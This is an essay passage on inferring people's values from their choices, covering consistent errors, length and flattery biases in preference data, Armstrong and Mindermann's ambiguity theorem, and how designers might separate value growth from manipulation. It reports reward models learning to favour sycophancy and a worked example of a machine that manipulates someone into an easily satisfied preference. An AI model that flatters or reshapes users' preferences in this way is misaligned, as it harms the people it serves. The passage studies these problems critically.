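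Benchmarks can test whether an AI assistant recognizes when a preference applies. *PairPref* (2026) keeps a person's preference and request the same and changes the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one case but not the other. For example, someone who likes short answers might ask about a contract out of curiosity, or just before signing it. The assistant chooses among four replies: one that follows the preference, one that departs from it and acknowledges this, one that departs from it silently, and one that answers an unrelated request. An assistant that always follows the preference will fail in half the situations, and so will one that never does. But *PairPref* specifies when the preference should apply, so it tests whether an assistant can use a sensible division between lasting preferences and circumstances, and leaves open whether a learner could find that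 division in someone's choices.

Someone also has to decide which circumstances may enter the map. If people judged the same distance to be less safe whenever the robot's warning light was red, the map would include the light's colour just as it includes the stove's heat, although the light may be only a frame. Unlike a feature that IRM has removed, the effect would remain visible. Participants in the robot study could move a slider to change the heat level and see how the preferred distances changed, so a person who found that the light made a difference could say whether it should.

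## Stable errors and changing values

Premise 5 is that the part of a person's choices that stays the same across contexts reflects the person's values and not a stable error. But people make some mistakes in every context, and comparing contexts cannot remove those. The opposite problem is that values can change, and a method that keeps only what stays the same will then discard them.

### A mistake in every context

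Suppose Mira cares only about safety when she travels, and an option loses half a point for every death she expects per million trips. The true risk of death is 4 in a million for driving to her sister's house and 1 in a million for flying there. But plane crashes are vivid, and Mira believes the risk of flying is 10 in a million. Driving therefore scores −2 and flying −5, so by the Bradley-Terry formula she flies 5% of the time. If she knew the true risks, she would fly 82% of the time.

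Mira overrates vivid risks equally when she chooses a beach, a neighbourhood or an insurance policy. A learner that compares these contexts will find the same aversion in all of them and keep it as a stable value. Goldin and Reck's consistency principle, which treats consistent choices as a guide to preferences, also fails for her because her error is consistent.

Leo makes the same choices as Mira for a different reason. He knows the true risks but dreads dying in a plane crash ten times as much as dying on the road, so flying also scores −5 for him. If asked to estimate the risks, he and Mira would give different answers. An assistant should book a car for Leo and show Mira the risk figures.

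### What annotators reward

A liking for long answers is the best-documented candidate for a stable error in preference data. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people scored answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher, the strongest association among the twelve features they measured. The association was weaker (1.84 points) later in the conversations, when both answers came from the same model, and stronger for controversial topics.

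In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in other data. They measured how well people's choices matched various traits of the answers, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers, wordiness scored 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. In another dataset, wordiness scored 0.30 and 0.32 with two sets of expert judgements, and 0.37 with both sets of non-expert judgements. A strict test of invariance might reject wordiness because its weight varies, but a test that tolerated such differences would keep it.

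Liking length is less clearly a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, so the ratings partly reflect what people want. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared pieces of legal work that a language model had written to different standards. The better work was usually longer. The researchers reversed the lengths in 300 comparisons and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. They warn that this need not be bias, because good legal work often covers more exceptions and so takes more words.

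Removing the effect of length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer answer.

Some of the bias comes from the reward model rather than from people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. On average, people leaned slightly against the added features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). In a sample of the training data for such models, annotators picked the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one. The answers with lists may often have been better for other reasons,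 but a model trained on these choices can learn to reward the list itself.

Flattery varies more between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The table gives this difference in percentage points for three public datasets.

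| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row is the most revealing, because agreeing with a valid claim is not flattery. Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, but Community Alignment annotators did not. A learner could detect this difference by comparing the two datasets, but if it instead divided Chatbot Arena by topic, it might find the bias in every topic.

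The difference may partly depend on whose claim it is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) predicts that, if people reward agreement with their own views, the bias will be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. People don't always prefer more flattering answers, either. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings improved as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the answers became sycophantic.

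Developers often check labels by seeing whether annotators agree. This catches one careless annotator's mistakes but not an error that everyone makes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators who work under the same conditions may make correlated errors and still agree with each other.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

The problem with Mira and Leo is an instance of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

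Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is short. For whatever behaviour we observe, we can define a planner that produces it regardless of the reward, and then attach any reward we like. If Mira always drove, for example, all of these explanations would fit:

| What Mira wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Safety | Picks what she thinks is safest, but overrates vivid risks |
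| Nothing | Drives whatever she wants |
| To drive | Picks what she wants most |
| Not to drive | Picks what she wants least |
| Danger | Tries to get the opposite of what she wants, but overrates vivid risks |

Most of these explanations are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

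Suppose the shortest program for any explanation of Mira's behaviour has 10,000 lines. Another program could use those lines to work out what she does, then add ten lines stating that she wants to do exactly that and always does what she wants. It would need at most 10,010 lines. Simplicity also doesn't establish whether she wants safety or danger, because reversing both the reward and the planner predicts the same behaviour and adds only a few lines.

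The sensible explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones, since it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In anchoring experiments, for example, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for chocolate more than how much they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is much longer, and present this as a conjecture. The proofs also assume a programming language that can express the extra steps briefly, because any explanation could be the shortest in a language designed for that purpose.

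People nevertheless infer each other's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann say this is because people share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Most reward models already rely on one, the Bradley-Terry assumption that mistakes are random.

### What extra contexts and assumptions add

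Observing more contexts does not by itself remove this ambiguity. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation in the environment. A new environment adds more behaviour to explain, but a planner that ignores the reward can produce that behaviour too.

Extra contexts do help once we have ruled out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Bob has been betting confidently and Alice calls, holding a hand that only one unlikely hand would beat. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. We could find out which by watching her play when she knows his cards, provided she wants the same thing in both games and chooses sensibly when she has the facts.

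A designer could apply this idea to Mira and Leo by adding a trusted context, one where there is reason to think people do not make the error. If both saw the true risks before choosing, Mira would start flying and Leo would keep driving. Mira's aversion would then vary between contexts, so an invariance method would remove it and keep Leo's. But the designer has to know that the risk figures correct a mistake. A film that temporarily made Leo forget his dread of flying would also make his aversion vary, and the method would then discard a real preference.

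It is harder to find contexts in which annotators' judgements can be trusted. Experts liked wordy answers nearly as much as non-experts did, so either expertise does not remove the bias or much of the preference is reasonable. A better test for flattery would be to compare the judgements of people who wrote the prompts with those of other people.

The model could also include known errors. If psychologists established that Mira overestimates the risk of anything vivid by a factor of ten, a learner could correct for that and recover her concern for safety. Researchers have used this approach to infer preferences together with particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. But the correction has to be right. If the learner applied Mira's correction to Leo, it would miss a preference he has.

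The designer could also ask people to reflect. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their values can change with the order of the questions, and that some participants in a study of the Allais paradox changed their minds after hearing an argument. Specific questions may work better than general ones. In the PRISM data, people's stated priorities did not reliably predict how much weight they gave to the text features meant to represent those priorities, but requests for shorter answers did predict the weight on length. A request doesn't prove that someone would endorse the preference after careful thought, but it provides evidence that their choices alone do not.

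### When the mistakes are known

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises because the observer doesn't know how wants lead to actions. Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, take the behavioural model as given and work out for which models an observer can tell, from choices made under different frames, which frame would help the person choose well.

A full model can still fall short. Suppose a diner always takes the first dish on the menu that is good enough, and that curry, pasta and soup are good enough for her but stew is not. If we watched her choose from every possible ordering of the menu, we would learn that she rejects stew, but not which of the other three she likes best, because she takes whichever of them comes first.

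If she instead compared the first two dishes and took the better one, six menus would be enough to show her preference between every pair. Both models describe her behaviour completely and make her choices depend on menu order, but only the second lets us recover her ranking. Netzer told the University of Zurich's news service that the success of nudging depends greatly on how we view human decision-making, and the same is true of attempts to learn values from choices across frames.

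### When the values change

So far, the problem has been errors that stay the same. Now suppose Tom's choices show no concern for animal welfare until he spends a summer working on a factory farm. Afterwards, animal welfare affects what he eats, wears and donates to. Over the same period, a betting company sends him promotions timed for evenings when he is lonely, and he starts to gamble. In each case, the weight on the relevant feature rises from 0 to 2.

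| | Weight before | Weight after | Learner that keeps what lasts | Learner that follows recent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gambling | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A learner that compares the two periods and keeps only what lasts will discard both changes. It treats Tom's moral growth like a spurious feature, and an assistant trained this way would go on recommending steak. A learner that follows his latest choices gets his concern for animals right but also accepts the gambling, and an assistant trained on its results would help the betting company. Since the two changes look the same in the weights, no rule that uses only the weights can keep one and reject the other.

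Sometimes a deeper value explains the change. Tom may always have opposed cruelty but not known how farms treat animals. A learner with a record of what he knew could then find one rule that fits both periods. But some people come to care about things that did not matter to them before, and no new fact fully explains why. Dold and Schubert (2018) suggest thinking of the self as a capacity to learn new preferences and reflect on them. If they are right, Tom's way of revising his preferences may be what persists, rather than any particular preference.

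Systems that learn from people can also change what those people want. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 participants. By the end of one that lasted three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI system as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their offline social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. A developer who learned only from their later choices would conclude that people want more sycophancy.

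Armstrong and Mindermann show why a machine that tries to satisfy inferred preferences may have an incentive to change them. Suppose leaving someone alone would be worth 10 to that person. The machine could instead induce a new preference that is very easy to satisfy. It assigns a 1% probability to this being what the person really wants, in which case the result would be worth 1,000. Otherwise it would be worth 5. The expected value of interfering is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15, so the machine interferes.

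They suggest defining such interference as putting people in situations where their behaviour serves their original wants badly. But this definition has no natural baseline for "badly". If the baseline is a perfectly rational person, a machine that leaves someone's ordinary mistakes alone also counts as interfering.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran call their proposal for this problem Constructive Alignment. They argue that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should limit and direct that influence rather than try to eliminate it. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change over time along with the rest of the world. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, subject to five "meta-preferences":

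- **Inner coherence:** it should not increase conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve of the course of events when looking back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or teaching by a human tutor.
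- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

This proposal would treat Tom's two changes differently. The promotions might violate inner coherence, because gambling conflicts with his longer-term goals, while his summer on the farm corrected a false belief. But the proposal is a framework without experiments, and each constraint has problems.

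Reflective endorsement depends on the preferences a person ends up with, so if manipulation succeeds completely, the person will approve of it. Judging by earlier preferences would not solve this, because the younger Tom might have found his later concern for animals ridiculous. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead require approval over a period of time, which would catch influence that people soon regret but not influence that lasts.

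Bounded influence can also be stricter on small, lasting growth than on brief, intense manipulation. It sets a budget for the total gap, summed over time, between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. Suppose a preference runs from 0 to 100, the gap is summed monthly, and the budget for a year is 20. A conversation that permanently shifts the preference by 2 points uses 24 over twelve months and exceeds the budget, while a campaign that shifts it by 10 points for one month uses only 10. A second limit caps the gap at any moment, but the campaign still passes if that cap is above 10.

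Comparing expected preferences can also hide influence altogether. If a system is equally likely to push someone 10 points towards either side of a political issue, the expected shift is zero. A designer could fix this by measuring the average size of the shifts instead.

Choosing the baseline is harder, because a rule that protects people from influence also protects the preferences they already have. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when those preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, and that designers need further moral commitments to say which changes are improvements.

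A cautious alternative would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran attribute this rule to Carroll and colleagues and object that it would usually recommend doing nothing. The rule would probably have kept Tom away from the farm, since his earlier preferences gave him no reason to go. The five constraints allow more, and because they apply together, one may rule out influence that another would permit. Slow influence that involves no false beliefs and leaves the person content could still satisfy all five.

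### Telling growth from manipulation

The history of a change is often more informative than the choices that follow it. *Data for IRL* describes a peaceful person who becomes violent after taking a drug. A learner that sees only the hours after the change will infer that the person wants to hurt people, unless it has a longer record showing that the drug came first. For Tom, a useful record would include the summer on the farm and the timing of the promotions.

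Correcting false beliefs is another test. If Tom gambles because he thinks he is due for a win, an explanation of the odds may change his mind. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, students' preferences about education changed when the students learned that some of their beliefs about learning were wrong. A preference that persists after a person receives accurate information is less likely to rest on deception, although an addiction can persist too.

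Researchers can also remove the influence and see what remains. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This suggests that some of their polarisation depended on continued use. A change that persists is harder to interpret, because beneficial changes, such as those from a good education, and harmful ones, such as a gambling habit, can both outlast their causes.

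Another experiment would use the same technique to push randomly chosen groups towards opposite conclusions. If promotions timed for lonely evenings could make people equally keen on gambling or on a savings scheme, their success would be little evidence of the merits of either. A farm visit is different if people's conclusions depend on what they see there, so that visitors to a cruel farm and a humane one come away with different views.

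People can also judge the change for themselves, preferably at several times and away from the system that influenced them. Beforehand, they can say what kinds of influence they would welcome, as when someone asks a friend to argue with them. Afterwards, they can learn what caused the change and who profited from it. If Tom still cares about animals after hearing the farmers' side, but is angry when he learns why the betting promotions arrived when they did, an assistant has good reason to treat the two changes differently.
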